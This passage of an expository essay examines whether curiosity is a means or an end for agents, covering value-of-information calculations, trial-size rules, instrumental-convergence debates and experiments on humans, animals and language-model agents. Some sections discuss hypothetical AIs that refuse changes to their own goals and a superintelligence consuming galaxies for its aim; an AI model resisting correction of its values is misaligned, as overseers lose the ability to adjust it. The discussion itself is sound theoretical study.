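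This is still a calculation, though a cruder one than the prospector's, because it weighs an expected benefit against what the agent gives up to get it. The agent could even follow the rule out of habit, without calculating each time, and its curiosity would remain instrumental as long as it would change the habit when checking stopped serving its goals. A habit that persisted regardless would work much like a drive. Soares and Yudkowsky accept that training could produce something like this, since an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to investigate.

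Their reply is less convincing for a learner without past cases to study. If each patch has a 3 in 400 chance of hiding something, there is a 47 per cent chance that the first 100 patches will all be empty. A learner that gave up then would never discover that checking was worthwhile. It could avoid this by learning from other people's records, or by starting with a prior that allowed for rare but valuable finds. A young animal has no such records, but an inherited drive can give it the benefit of its ancestors' experience.

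Sometimes a surprise doesn't resemble any earlier case, and the agent needs a new kind of explanation. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) treats widening the range of hypotheses as an action that uses resources and brings benefits over all the agent's remaining steps. An agent can't list the benefits of explanations it hasn't thought of, but it can estimate how often looking for new ones has helped before. That estimate will be rough, and least reliable when the agent's situation is least like its past.

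## How much knowledge a goal calls for

Checking an odd patch of dirt was worth 1.5 minutes on average, which justifies digging there but not studying geology. The value of information can be positive but tiny, and how much an agent should learn depends mainly on how often it will use the answer. Suppose a cook can spend 30 minutes learning a technique that saves a minute per meal. If he will cook only 20 more meals, the technique will save him less time than it takes to learn. If he will cook 1,000, it will save him 1,000 minutes. The value of a fact grows in proportion to the number of uses, *N*, while the time needed to learn it stays the same.

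### The square-root rule

An agent can usually also choose how thoroughly to learn something. In 1963 the statisticians Anscombe and Colton each studied this choice for doctors comparing two treatments. Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017) describe Anscombe's model in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*. In the model, *N* patients will each get one of the treatments. Some are in a trial, where half get each treatment, and everyone who comes later gets the one that did better.

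A large trial gives many patients the worse treatment, while a small one may pick the wrong winner. If the trial tests each treatment *n* times, the best *n* follows from three steps:

1. In the trial, *n* patients get the worse treatment, so the cost of testing is proportional to *n*.
2. The trial's estimate of the difference between the treatments has a typical error proportional to 1/√*n*. The doctor is likely to pick the wrong winner only if the true difference is about that small or smaller. The chance of such a small difference is also roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, and so is the harm per patient from a wrong choice. Multiplying the two gives an average loss proportional to 1/*n* per later patient, or *N*/*n* in total.
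3. The total loss is therefore *an* + *bN*/*n*, for some constants *a* and *b*. It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives *n* = √(*bN*/*a*).

For example, suppose the doctor thinks every cure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each treatment. On average, the better treatment then cures 2/3 of patients, and the winner of the trial cures 2/3 − 1/(6(*n* + 1)). The best *n* is very close to √(*N*/2) − 1. The table compares the results with those of giving everyone the better treatment from the start.

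| Patients in all | Tests of each treatment | Share of patients in the trial | Cures lost in the trial | Cures lost afterwards | Cures lost with no trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 9% | 3 | 3 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 99 | 1% | 33 | 33 | 3,333 |
| 2,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% | 333 | 333 | 333,333 |

With a hundred times as many patients, the doctor should run about ten times as many tests. The amount worth learning therefore grows without limit as the stakes rise, but the share of total effort spent on learning falls toward zero.

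The rule doesn't depend on this particular prior. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, derive the same square-root rule for many common kinds of outcome and many ways of valuing them. They also show that it holds for an agent that discounts the future, with 1/(1 − discount factor) in place of *N*. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore acts like a population of 100, and a factor of 0.9 like a population of 10.

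### When studying more is worse than not studying

Some costs of learning don't depend on how much the agent learns, and these can make even a small study a mistake. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018) consider a trial for children with severe haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder. It would compare treatment on demand, the standard care in their example, with preventive treatment tailored to each child. The trial would cost $1 million plus $5,000 per patient, and its result would apply to about 4,000 patients over 20 years. Only one in five new patients would join while it ran.

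The best trial has 46 patients. With it, the expected benefit over treating everyone on demand is about $141 million. But earlier studies already favour preventive treatment, and by the same formula, adopting it without a trial has an expected benefit of about $140 million. The information from the trial is worth having, but it adds only 1 per cent to the expected benefit.

A conventional calculation, which sets fixed limits on the chances of error and ignores population size, gives a trial size of 268 patients. That trial would bring only $109 million, much less than running no trial, mainly because another 1,072 patients would get the older treatment during recruitment. If there are fewer than about 3,400 patients in all, the best choice under the formula is to run no trial. These figures assume that joint damage can be priced and that the earlier studies, which covered fewer than 30 patients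 per treatment, are reliable.

### Learners that adapt

A trial of fixed size is wasteful when it soon becomes obvious which treatment is better. In the last row of the table, 999 patients get the worse treatment even if it cures 10 per cent of patients and the other cures 90 per cent. For those cure rates, the logarithmic bound on uniformly good learners is only about 8 patients. An adaptive learner can stop early when the difference is large and test for longer only when it is small.

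In Anscombe's own model, the doctor could stop the trial after any pair of patients. In the 1940s Abraham Wald had shown that checking the results along the way reduces the average number of patients a test needs, without making errors more likely. Jobjörnsson and Christensen note that researchers running large trials still often fix the number of patients in advance or check the results only once or twice.

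### A galaxy of cheesecake

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an extreme case, a superintelligence that wants only to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to taste different ones. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, until it expected almost no further improvement. It would then turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

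This agent would learn far more than any human scientist. Soares and Yudkowsky suppose that it would use the same galaxy to investigate every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Yet it would devote only a billionth of its resources to exploring and then stop for good. In the example, the agent's tastes are stable and it doesn't mind repetition. An agent that disliked repetition would keep trying new recipes, but it would do so for the variety.

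The figure of one galaxy is only illustrative, but a rough estimate suggests that it would be ample. If each galaxy could make 10⁴⁰ cheesecakes, the formula behind the table gives about 4.5 × 10²⁴ tastings in all for comparing two recipes. That is less than a millionth of a billionth of one galaxy's output, and the agent could use the rest to try other recipes.

### Goals that call for little

An agent with a short horizon should learn little. The agent with four pulls left, for example, gave up on an arm after a single failure. An agent also has no reason to test an option it already understands. When Stallard and colleagues compare a new treatment with one known to cure half of all patients, the best trial for a population of 100 gives the new treatment to nine patients and doesn't test the old one.

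Modest goals can also limit how much an agent learns. The economist Herbert Simon combined "satisfy" and "suffice" into "satisficing", his word for seeking an option that is good enough instead of the best. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, apply this to a choice among slot machines, or "arms". Their agent accepts an arm as good enough once it reaches a set level of confidence that the arm's average reward meets a target.

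If the agent accepts some chance δ of being wrong, it can settle on an arm after a finite number of pulls. The number grows roughly as log(1/δ)/ε², where ε is how far an unsatisfactory arm falls short of the target. Halving ε quadruples the pulls, and reducing δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent slightly more than doubles them. The number doesn't depend on the horizon, so this agent doesn't need to learn more for a billion rounds than for a million.

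This result follows partly from Reverdy and colleagues' definition of success, which counts no loss once the agent is confident enough, even if it is wrong. They argue that an agent that demands certainty will never stop exploring, because no finite number of pulls can provide it. So a low target doesn't guarantee that an agent will seek little information. For example, an agent that wants one cup of coffee, and wants to be as sure as possible that it has one, could keep checking forever.

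### When a tendency to investigate pays

The same reasoning explains why curiosity is useful to some creatures and not to others. It pays only under certain conditions, most of which affect how often the learner can use a discovery:

- **Novelty.** If the environment never changes, evolution or training can build in the right response. If it changes too fast, a discovery goes out of date before the learner can use it.
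- **Usable knowledge.** The learner must be able to act on what it finds and to remember it. A plant has little use for curiosity because it can do so little with a discovery.
- **A long enough life.** The young have more time to benefit from learning, which may help to explain why they are usually more curious than the old.
- **No shared experience to copy.** A kitten has to learn to pounce through clumsy play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could simply load what earlier robots had learned.

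The last condition affects a group differently from a single learner. Suppose 10,000 robots each have to choose between the same two methods 200 times. If they can't communicate, each should run 18 tests, as in the first row of the table, for a total of 180,000. If they pool their results, they face 2,000,000 choices together and need only 1,998 tests, so four in five robots never have to test anything. Each robot might even stick to one hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, while the group learns from all of them.

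Sharing knowledge reduces each individual's need for curiosity, but it makes each discovery more valuable because every member can use it. A group that shares everything would investigate questions that no single member had the resources to study. It would still have to explore whatever its records didn't cover.

### Does almost any goal call for science?

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that highly capable agents with very different goals share some intermediate aims. Both include self-improvement, and Bostrom's list includes better cognition and better technology. The argument about *N* partly supports them. An agent can use statistics, physics or a better method of reasoning in a great many later decisions, so general knowledge may be worth a lot of time and resources even if it helps only slightly each time.

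Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that an aim can be useful to achieve without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, since that would only delay the delivery.

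Gallow then asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random, with each possible world assigned an independent random value. Given two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Given three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose an act with a predictable outcome. The value of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, so it tends to fall in the middle, while a predictable act is more likely to be the best or the worst.

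He also finds tendencies to keep the same desires and to choose acts that leave more choices for later, but no tendency to seek better cognition or technology. Improving its own mind may even make the agent's future less predictable, since it can't tell what a cleverer version of itself would choose.

Gallow's model gives some support to gathering information, because looking first gives the agent more possible plans. Suppose an agent has two acts and can make a free observation with two equally likely results. It has four plans if it looks and two if it doesn't. If its values are drawn at random from a bell curve, it will prefer to look about 58 per cent of the time. Good's theorem gives a stronger result because it assumes the agent doesn't care about looking for its own sake, whereas Gallow's agents may care about anything.

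Assigning each world an independent random value is a questionable way to model real goals, because it allows an agent to love one world and hate another that differs by a single atom. An agent that wants cheesecake values similar worlds similarly, and can usually make more cheesecake if it understands farming and chemistry. Gallow's results are therefore good evidence that rationality alone doesn't lead to science, but weak evidence about agents with large, orderly goals.

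Sharadin argues for a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire vast resources rather than none, but many give it no reason to acquire vast resources rather than moderate ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

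Sharadin's argument is about physical resources, but it applies at least as well to knowledge. For most goals, learning a great deal is better than learning nothing, but often no better than learning a moderate amount. Learning a great deal can also be worse than learning nothing, as it was in the haemophilia trial with 268 patients.

The objection is weaker for open-ended goals, such as Bostrom's example of calculating as many digits of pi as possible. No moderate amount of computing power is enough, so the agent has a reason to learn whatever would help it build more or faster computers. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even this agent has a reason to stop studying when further study would reduce the total number of digits it calculates. Only an agent that values knowledge for its own sake, like the knowledge-seeking agent, has a reason to learn as much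 as it can.

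## How behaviour can show whether curiosity is a means or an end

Agents that want information for its uses often act like agents that want it for its own sake, because most useful observations are also informative. For example, someone who watched the cheesecake-loving superintelligence only while it was tasting recipes might conclude that it loved knowledge. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, we need situations in which an observation is useful or informative, but not both.

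### Separating usefulness from information

Suppose an agent has some goal and may also care about learning. The most it will pay for an observation is then roughly

price = *V* + λ*I*,

where *V* is the value of the information for the goal, *I* is the information the agent expects to gain, in bits, and λ is what it would pay for a bit that had no use. If its curiosity is purely instrumental, λ is zero.

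The prospector's sounding was worth more to him in money than it cost, so we can't infer anything about λ from his buying it. If a court forbade drilling, *V* would fall to zero. If he would then still pay up to $800 for the sounding's 0.16 bits, λ would be 800 ÷ 0.16, or $5,000 per bit.

We can also offer him the financial benefit of a sounding without the knowledge it gives. With a free sounding, the site is worth $32,500 to him on average. If he cares only about average dollars, he should be as happy to sell the site unexamined for that sum as to keep it and have the free sounding. If he also wants to know what is underground, he will ask for more.

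The table gives these two tests and four others.

| Test | Curiosity as a means | Curiosity as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent pay for information that can't change any act? | No | Yes |
| Does it explore less as a deadline nears? | Yes, and it gives up nothing to learn on the last choice | No, if there is still something to learn |
| Does it stop once nothing relevant to its decisions remains? | Yes | No |
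| Do its questions change when the reward changes? | Yes | No |
| Does it ignore a source of useless noise? | Yes | Yes if it values learning, no if it values surprise |
| Does it accept the benefit without the knowledge? | Yes | Only for extra compensation |

The noise test distinguishes agents that value learning from agents that value surprise. It can't show whether curiosity is a means or an end, because a knowledge-seeking agent also ignores noise. Many agents will have mixed motives, and for them the tests measure how large λ is.

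### Trying the tests on known goals

Simulated agents are useful for checking these tests because the programmer knows the agents' goals. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared reward-maximisers with knowledge-seeking agents in a ten-by-ten maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward 75 per cent of the time when an agent stood on it. The reward-maximisers had mostly stopped exploring by step 150. An information-seeker, like the one in the *AIXIjs* maze, ignored the dispenser and kept exploring long after that. The third test identifies the agents' goals correctly in this case.

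Behaviour can also mislead, because agents with different goals can act alike. In another version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was. After finding it, the reward-maximiser stayed for the reward. The surprise-seekers stayed too, because the dispenser's irregular payouts, which gave 0.81 bits of surprise per step, were the only thing they still couldn't predict. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, which would have looked like exploration to an observer.

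Aslanides and colleagues also gave the reward-maximiser a broader prior, so that it was unsure about the layout and the number of dispensers as well. Its goal was the same, but it explored much more of the maze and could leave a dispenser it had found because there might be a better one elsewhere. The amount an agent explores is therefore poor evidence of what it wants. Changing one thing about the agent's situation and seeing how its behaviour changes is more informative.

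### Choices with and without a future

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, did this by changing the number of free choices people had. In their Horizon Task, 31 students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. For the first four rounds of each game, the researchers told the students which machine to play. In some games the students saw one machine pay once and the other three times, and in others they saw each pay twice. They then had either one free choice or six, and knew which.

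With one free choice, *V* is zero, because there is no later choice to improve. The four compulsory rounds matter because people who choose freely learn more about the machine that pays better, which makes it hard to separate the effects of reward and information.

If the less familiar machine's average so far is ahead by *d* points (negative if it is behind), the researchers' model gives the probability of choosing it as

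1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*d* + α)/σ)),

leaving out a small preference for the left or right side. The information bonus α is how many points the less familiar machine can be behind before people choose it less than half the time. The decision noise σ measures how erratically they choose. For example, suppose the machine is 8 points behind and σ is 5. Without a bonus, people choose it 17 per cent of the time, and with a bonus of 8 they choose it 50 per cent of the time. Doubling the noise instead, with no bonus, gives 31 per cent. Researchers call the effect of the bonus directed exploration and the effect of the noise random exploration. Games in which students had seen both machines equally often help to separate the two, because only noise can make people choose the worse machine there.

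With six free choices, students chose the less familiar machine half the time even when it was 8 points behind. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger bonus with six choices than with one, and 28 had more noise. This is good evidence that much of their exploration was instrumental, since a fixed taste for information would give the same bonus in both cases. But their bonus was larger than the optimal plan required. The excess could be terminal curiosity, or the students could have overestimated *V*, which is hard to calculate.

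A bonus on the last choice would also be hard to interpret, because people differ in how much they like options of unknown quality. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* treats games with one free choice as a baseline for this reason. We could separate this liking from curiosity by showing people what both machines pay, whichever they choose. Only people who like the unknown would then have a reason to prefer the unfamiliar machine, because choosing it would give them no extra information.

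Two later findings fit the instrumental explanation. Discounting the future should affect exploration in the same way as a nearer deadline, and *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports such a link. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that stimulating an area at the front of the brain reduced directed exploration, or deliberate information-seeking, when six choices remained but not when only one did. Random exploration didn't change in either case, so the brain may handle the two kinds of exploration separately.

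Random exploration is weaker evidence of any goal. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration in older adults, but that doesn't mean they value information less. Choices that look random may also come from consistent influences that the model leaves out. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* tries to distinguish such influences from true randomness.

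In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues adapted the task for rats. Six rats ran between feeders, each of which gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water, from 0 to 5, throughout a game. The researchers guided a rat to one feeder, then gave it 1, 6 or 15 free choices between that feeder and an unknown one. If the known feeder gives 3 drops and the rat has six choices, staying there earns 18 drops. Trying the other feeder and then keeping the better one earns 2.5 + 5 × 3.5 = 20 on average. A rat that knew the rules and wanted only sugar water would therefore try the unknown feeder if the known one gave at most 2 drops with one choice, 3 with six, and 4 with fifteen.

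The rats did explore to gain information, but unlike people, they explored less when they had more choices. Neither kind of curiosity predicts this. Although they played thousands of games, the rats may not have understood the deadline as the researchers intended. The deadline test can reveal an agent's goal only if the agent knows about the deadline and can plan for it.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

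A stricter test removes the later choices. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) reports an experiment in which two macaque monkeys chose between two coloured targets before getting a drink of water. The drink was equally likely to be large or small, whatever they chose. One colour led to a symbol that showed the size of the drink, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it nearly always.

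The news might still have been useful if it helped a monkey prepare its mouth for the water. In a second version of the experiment, another symbol always revealed the size well before the drink arrived, so the monkeys' choice affected only how soon they knew. They still preferred to know sooner, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices. The researchers also recorded 47 neurons, probably ones that release dopamine, that signalled changes in how much water a monkey expected. These neurons tended to respond more to the informative target, as though news were a reward. This doesn't show whether the monkeys were born preferring to know sooner or learned to, because such neurons also respond to signs an animal has learned to associate with reward.

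The monkeys gave up nothing to get the news, so even a tiny λ could explain their choices. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) therefore charged people for news in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. In each trial, a person had an even chance of winning 20 cents and chose one of two sets of five cards to watch being turned over before learning the result. One set showed whether the person had won, and the other was meaningless. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from a win. At 5 cents, choosing it reduced average winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

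Forty people chose the informative set on 44 per cent of trials and gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings on average. Another 40 people gave almost the same results. They chose the informative set less often as its price rose, but some still paid at the highest price.

Bennett and colleagues compared two models that both allowed for errors, since a few careless choices could explain some of these purchases. The model that included a dislike of prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the first 40 people better than the model based only on money. It also fitted better when the researchers left out the free trials. Interest in the news didn't fall significantly over the experiment, as it might have if people had bought news only to learn how the game worked.

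People will also accept pain to get information. In *When knowledge hurts*, volunteers accepted even high levels of it in nearly half of trials to learn immediately the result of a coin-flip lottery they couldn't change. These experiments are good evidence that people want some information beyond any use it has in the laboratory, but they don't show why.

### The pleasure of good news

Someone might pay for early news to enjoy looking forward to a win. If this pleasure, often called savouring, is proportional to the probability of winning, news adds nothing to it on average. With an even chance of winning, a person waiting without the news has half the full pleasure, while the news brings an even chance of full pleasure or none, which also averages half. If the pleasure instead rises with the square of the probability, waiting without the news gives 0.25 of the full pleasure, while the news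 still gives 0.5 on average. The news then has value because the graph of pleasure against probability bends upwards, as in Ramsey's picture, even though no act depends on the news.

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* uses a theory of this kind to explain a later experiment with monkeys. The monkeys strongly preferred a target that always led to news over one that did so half the time, and they preferred the second target over one that never did. Savouring and curiosity both predict this order, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

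Changing the odds of winning may not separate them either. For the person in the example, news adds *p* − *p*² to the pleasure on average, where *p* is the chance of winning. Like uncertainty, this increase is greatest at 50 per cent and equal at 25 and 75 per cent. News about losses is a better test. If dread also rises with the square of the probability, learning whether a loss has happened increases dread on average, so this person would avoid the news. Someone who wanted information for its own sake would seek news about losses as readily as news about gains. *Curiosity or savouring* used lotteries with coloured marbles to vary uncertainty separately from gains and losses, and found that both affected how much people wanted to know.

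Another experiment put the two motives in competition. Each of 257 people saw pairs of lotteries that would both pay out, but could learn the result of only one before being told the total. If the prizes have variances of 1,800 and 200, looking at the first leaves a variance of only 200 in the total, so someone who wants to reduce uncertainty should look at that one. Someone who wants good news should look at the lottery with the higher average prize. About half of the people tended to choose the lottery with the higher variance and the one with the higher average prize, while 17 per cent responded only to uncertainty and 18 per cent only to the size of the prize. When 140 people did the same with losses, they generally preferred to look at the smaller loss.

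People also seek information because it is useful. *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes* measures three reasons for seeking information: how people expect it to make them feel, how uncertain they are, and whether they could act on it. *Multifaceted information-seeking motives in children* (Molinaro, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, 2023) examines mixed motives in 521 children aged 4 to 12.

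Even someone who seeks good and bad news equally may not value knowledge itself. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* suggests that people find the uncertainty behind their curiosity unpleasant, so they may want an answer mainly for relief. Bennett and colleagues point out that a dislike of uncertainty and an appetite for information can predict the same choices. But if relief is the goal, a person should be as happy with a distraction that ends the discomfort as with the answer.

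### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Almost any behaviour is optimal for some goal and prior. We could always say that an agent wants to do what it did, or that a dogmatic prior made it afraid to do anything else. A less extreme example is someone who pays 5 cents for useless news about the lottery, at an average cost of 2.5 cents. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the news will reveal a pattern worth $2.50 to her, she breaks even on average and may want only money. The researchers told participants that the results were already fixed, but couldn't make them believe it.

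The tests are still useful. A strange belief that explains one of the agent's choices would also affect its other choices, so an explanation has to fit its behaviour across several tests. But we can't infer the agent's goal without assuming something about its beliefs.

A habit can also look like terminal curiosity. Suppose someone has found information useful in 9,000 of 10,000 past cases and treats the lottery as another such case. The first experiment by Bennett and colleagues had 112 trials. If she bought useless news in every trial, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior would lower her estimate of the chance that news is useful only from 0.90 to 0.89. Her steady interest would then reflect long experience outside the laboratory, where Bennett and colleagues say a taste for information may well be useful. With only 100 past cases, 90 of them useful, the estimate would fall to 0.43, so a change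 in her interest would be easier to detect.

*V* is hard to reduce to zero when the horizon is very long. A student who expects to play similar slot machines next week can still learn something useful from the last choice in a game. For the superintelligence with a billion galaxies, a fact with a one in a billion chance of making its cheesecake 1 per cent better is worth a hundredth of a galaxy, so it might investigate almost anything, as a knowledge-seeking agent would.

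### Which tests to combine

The table shows how these explanations differ. In the last column, the researcher offers the agent whatever else the answer would bring, such as money, pleasure or relief, without giving the answer itself.

| What drives the agent | Buys useless news about losses | Buys pure noise | Keeps buying useless news after long experience | Accepts the other benefits without the answer |
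|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief or habit | At first | No | No | Yes |
| Pleasure in anticipation | No | No | Only about gains | Yes |
| Relief from uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taste for surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning for its own sake | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last column and the noise test together rule out the most alternatives. Of these five agents, only the one that values learning for its own sake both refuses the other benefits and ignores noise. An agent might still refuse because it expected the answer to be more useful than the researcher thought, so the researcher should repeat the offer after the agent has received useless answers for a long time.

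None of the experiments above offered people or animals the benefit without the answer, and it would be hard to give a person exactly the relief that an answer would bring. The test is easier with a machine whose reward the researcher controls. The researcher can give the machine its reward directly, then change what it is rewarded for and see whether its questions change too.

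## Whether curiosity as a means turns into an end

Behaviour can at best show what an agent values now. An agent that is curious only for the sake of its other goals might later come to value knowledge for itself. If it can change its own goals, it might choose to add this one. Training or natural selection could instead give it that goal, regardless of what it would have chosen, as evolution seems to have done with us.

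### Why a planner would refuse the drive

Soares argued in 2023 that an agent can need to behave curiously without caring about curiosity itself. He compared curiosity to survival. A machine can't fetch the coffee if a truck has hit it, so it should reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, because it can predict that the plan would fail. In the same way, it can investigate whatever puzzles it because it expects to use the answers. Soares didn't rule out that a machine might develop something like a drive, but he objected to inferring that it would value curiosity as an end just because the behaviour is useful.

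He and Yudkowsky argue more fully in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a clever agent without a delight in discovery would not need to add it to itself. An agent like the prospector already seeks information whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so it has what the delight would give it. They call it a false dilemma to say that an agent must either have this delight or never learn anything, and perhaps even die from not knowing some fact. Delight can also misdirect. Human curiosity draws people to useless puzzle games, and many students find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is far more useful.

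Their main example is a machine that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone offers to make it capable of happiness. The machine correctly predicts that it would then be happy and wouldn't want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some of its resources on being happy. Using even 1 per cent of them that way would mean about 1 per cent fewer cubes, so the machine refuses.

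A machine deciding whether to value curiosity for its own sake gives no weight to the fact that it would approve of the change afterwards. People reason the same way. You wouldn't take a pill that made you care about titanium cubes above all else, even though you would beg to stay that way after taking it. Soares and Yudkowsky think a machine would regard a pill for curiosity as we would regard one that made us love opening car doors. The car door pill wouldn't make us better at buying groceries, and we might stay in the car park opening and closing the door. Even a machine that wanted to feel good would have no reason to make the feeling depend on discovery, since it could feel good all the time.

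### What the refusal depends on

This argument assumes that the agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. An agent that maximises expected utility does this, because changing its goals is an act with consequences like any other. But some goals, as Soares and Yudkowsky acknowledge, are about the agent's own goals. Someone who wishes she loved learning, for example, has a reason to take the pill.

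The argument also assumes that the agent can already estimate the value of information well. The worm-eating bird couldn't, and it ate far more worms when its reward favoured novelty. If the bird knew this and could edit its own reward, its desire for worms would lead it to make novelty a terminal goal.

A bird with such a poor model of its world probably wouldn't know this, though. The change would also be risky, because the bird would then value novelty more than worms and would refuse to change back even if it later gained a perfect memory. A rule such as "search the corridor you have neglected longest" could bring most of the benefit, and the bird could drop the rule when it stopped working. So even a limited agent that understands its limits has a reason to prefer such a rule to a new goal.

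Finally, the agent has to be able to control its own goals. Otherwise, training can change them whether or not the agent would have agreed.

### Whether an agent would keep a drive it already had

Soares and Yudkowsky also predict that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with calculation. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to use its limited resources efficiently, and they expect calculation to be more efficient than a feeling. In a footnote, they limit this prediction to AIs that don't "otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way".

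A simple example shows why that condition matters. Let λ again be the value an agent places on a bit of information that has no other use. If the agent keeps its curiosity, it expects to achieve 90 units of its other goal and learn 20 bits. If it replaced its curiosity with pure calculation, it would expect to achieve 100 units and learn 5 bits. By its present goals, the replacement is an improvement only if 100 + 5λ > 90 + 20λ, or λ < 2/3. An agent that values knowledge more than this keeps its curiosity for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses happiness.

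An agent that values knowledge as an end might still give up the feeling of curiosity. If the feeling led it to puzzle games when it could learn more elsewhere, it could calculate which inquiries would teach it most and pursue those instead. It would then resemble the knowledge-seeking agent, which values information but needs no feelings to find it. The prediction that calculation will replace drives is therefore plausible for a drive that only triggers useful behaviour, but it doesn't apply to knowledge the agent already values as an end.

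### How training can make a means into an end

A learner has to explore long before it can plan. Its designer may give it an intrinsic reward for exploring, or may reward only the successes that exploring leads to. Either way, training strengthens whatever made the learner explore, which at that stage is unlikely to be a calculation of the value of information. By the time the learner can calculate this value, it may already value exploration for its own sake.

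Soares and Yudkowsky write that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. They imagine an AI that wants computer code to use memory elegantly because an instinct for this once helped it with a goal it has since outgrown.

Evolution separates means from ends in a similar way. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes an organism's terminal goal as surviving long enough to reproduce, and its instrumental goals as things like following chemical trails and keeping a steady temperature. The terminal goal operates across generations and the instrumental ones within a lifetime, so a bacterium can pursue the means all its life without any idea of what they are for. An animal's curiosity may work the same way.

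A machine that learns its goals from people can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may eat them only for her health. Common methods of learning a reward from human choices don't distinguish these two reasons, and in a simple example the paper shows that confusing them can lead to very bad outcomes. Similarly, an assistant that watched the prospector buy one sounding after another might conclude that he liked soundings, and keep paying $10,000 for each even after a court had forbidden him to drill. The paper's example shows that the mistake can be serious, but not how often a learner would make it about curiosity.

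### What trained agents have shown

A direct test would be to train an agent to explore for some reward, then check whether it kept exploring once exploration no longer earned any. Recent studies of language models examine closely related questions but don't include this test.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues hid complete solutions in the computer environments of language-model agents. The agents often came across a solution but seldom opened or ran it.

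| Kind of task | Attempts in which the agent came across the solution | Attempts in which it opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The researchers trained one copy of a model on the app tasks alone and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On the app tasks, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often in a single attempt (44 per cent against 35) but used the hidden solution less often (3.7 per cent of attempts against 6.3). Given ten attempts at each task, it solved slightly fewer tasks than the other copy. Training for success on a narrow set of tasks had apparently made it investigate less.

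Longer reasoning had the opposite effect. On the command-line tasks, one model used 18 per cent of the solutions it came across when set to reason briefly, and 46 per cent when set to reason at length. We would expect this if the model investigated because it had worked out that investigating would help.

These results give no sign that exploring had become an end for the agents. But they cover only the behaviour of models from 2025, and an agent might leave a ready-made solution alone because it thinks using it would be cheating.

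*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the preferences models stated in 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two outcomes. One starting situation might lead to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that values the outcomes at 1 and 0, and the starting situations only as means, should value those situations at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it wasn't just a product of the method. This suggests that more capable models are more consistent in valuing means according to the outcomes they lead to, at least in short scenarios, but it doesn't show whether they would value knowledge this way.

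Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, question whether language-model agents are curious. They would call a system curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, learns from the results and retains what it has learned. In their example, a curious agent studying a new material would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the most informative experiment, whereas an agent that thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in an arbitrary order is not curious.

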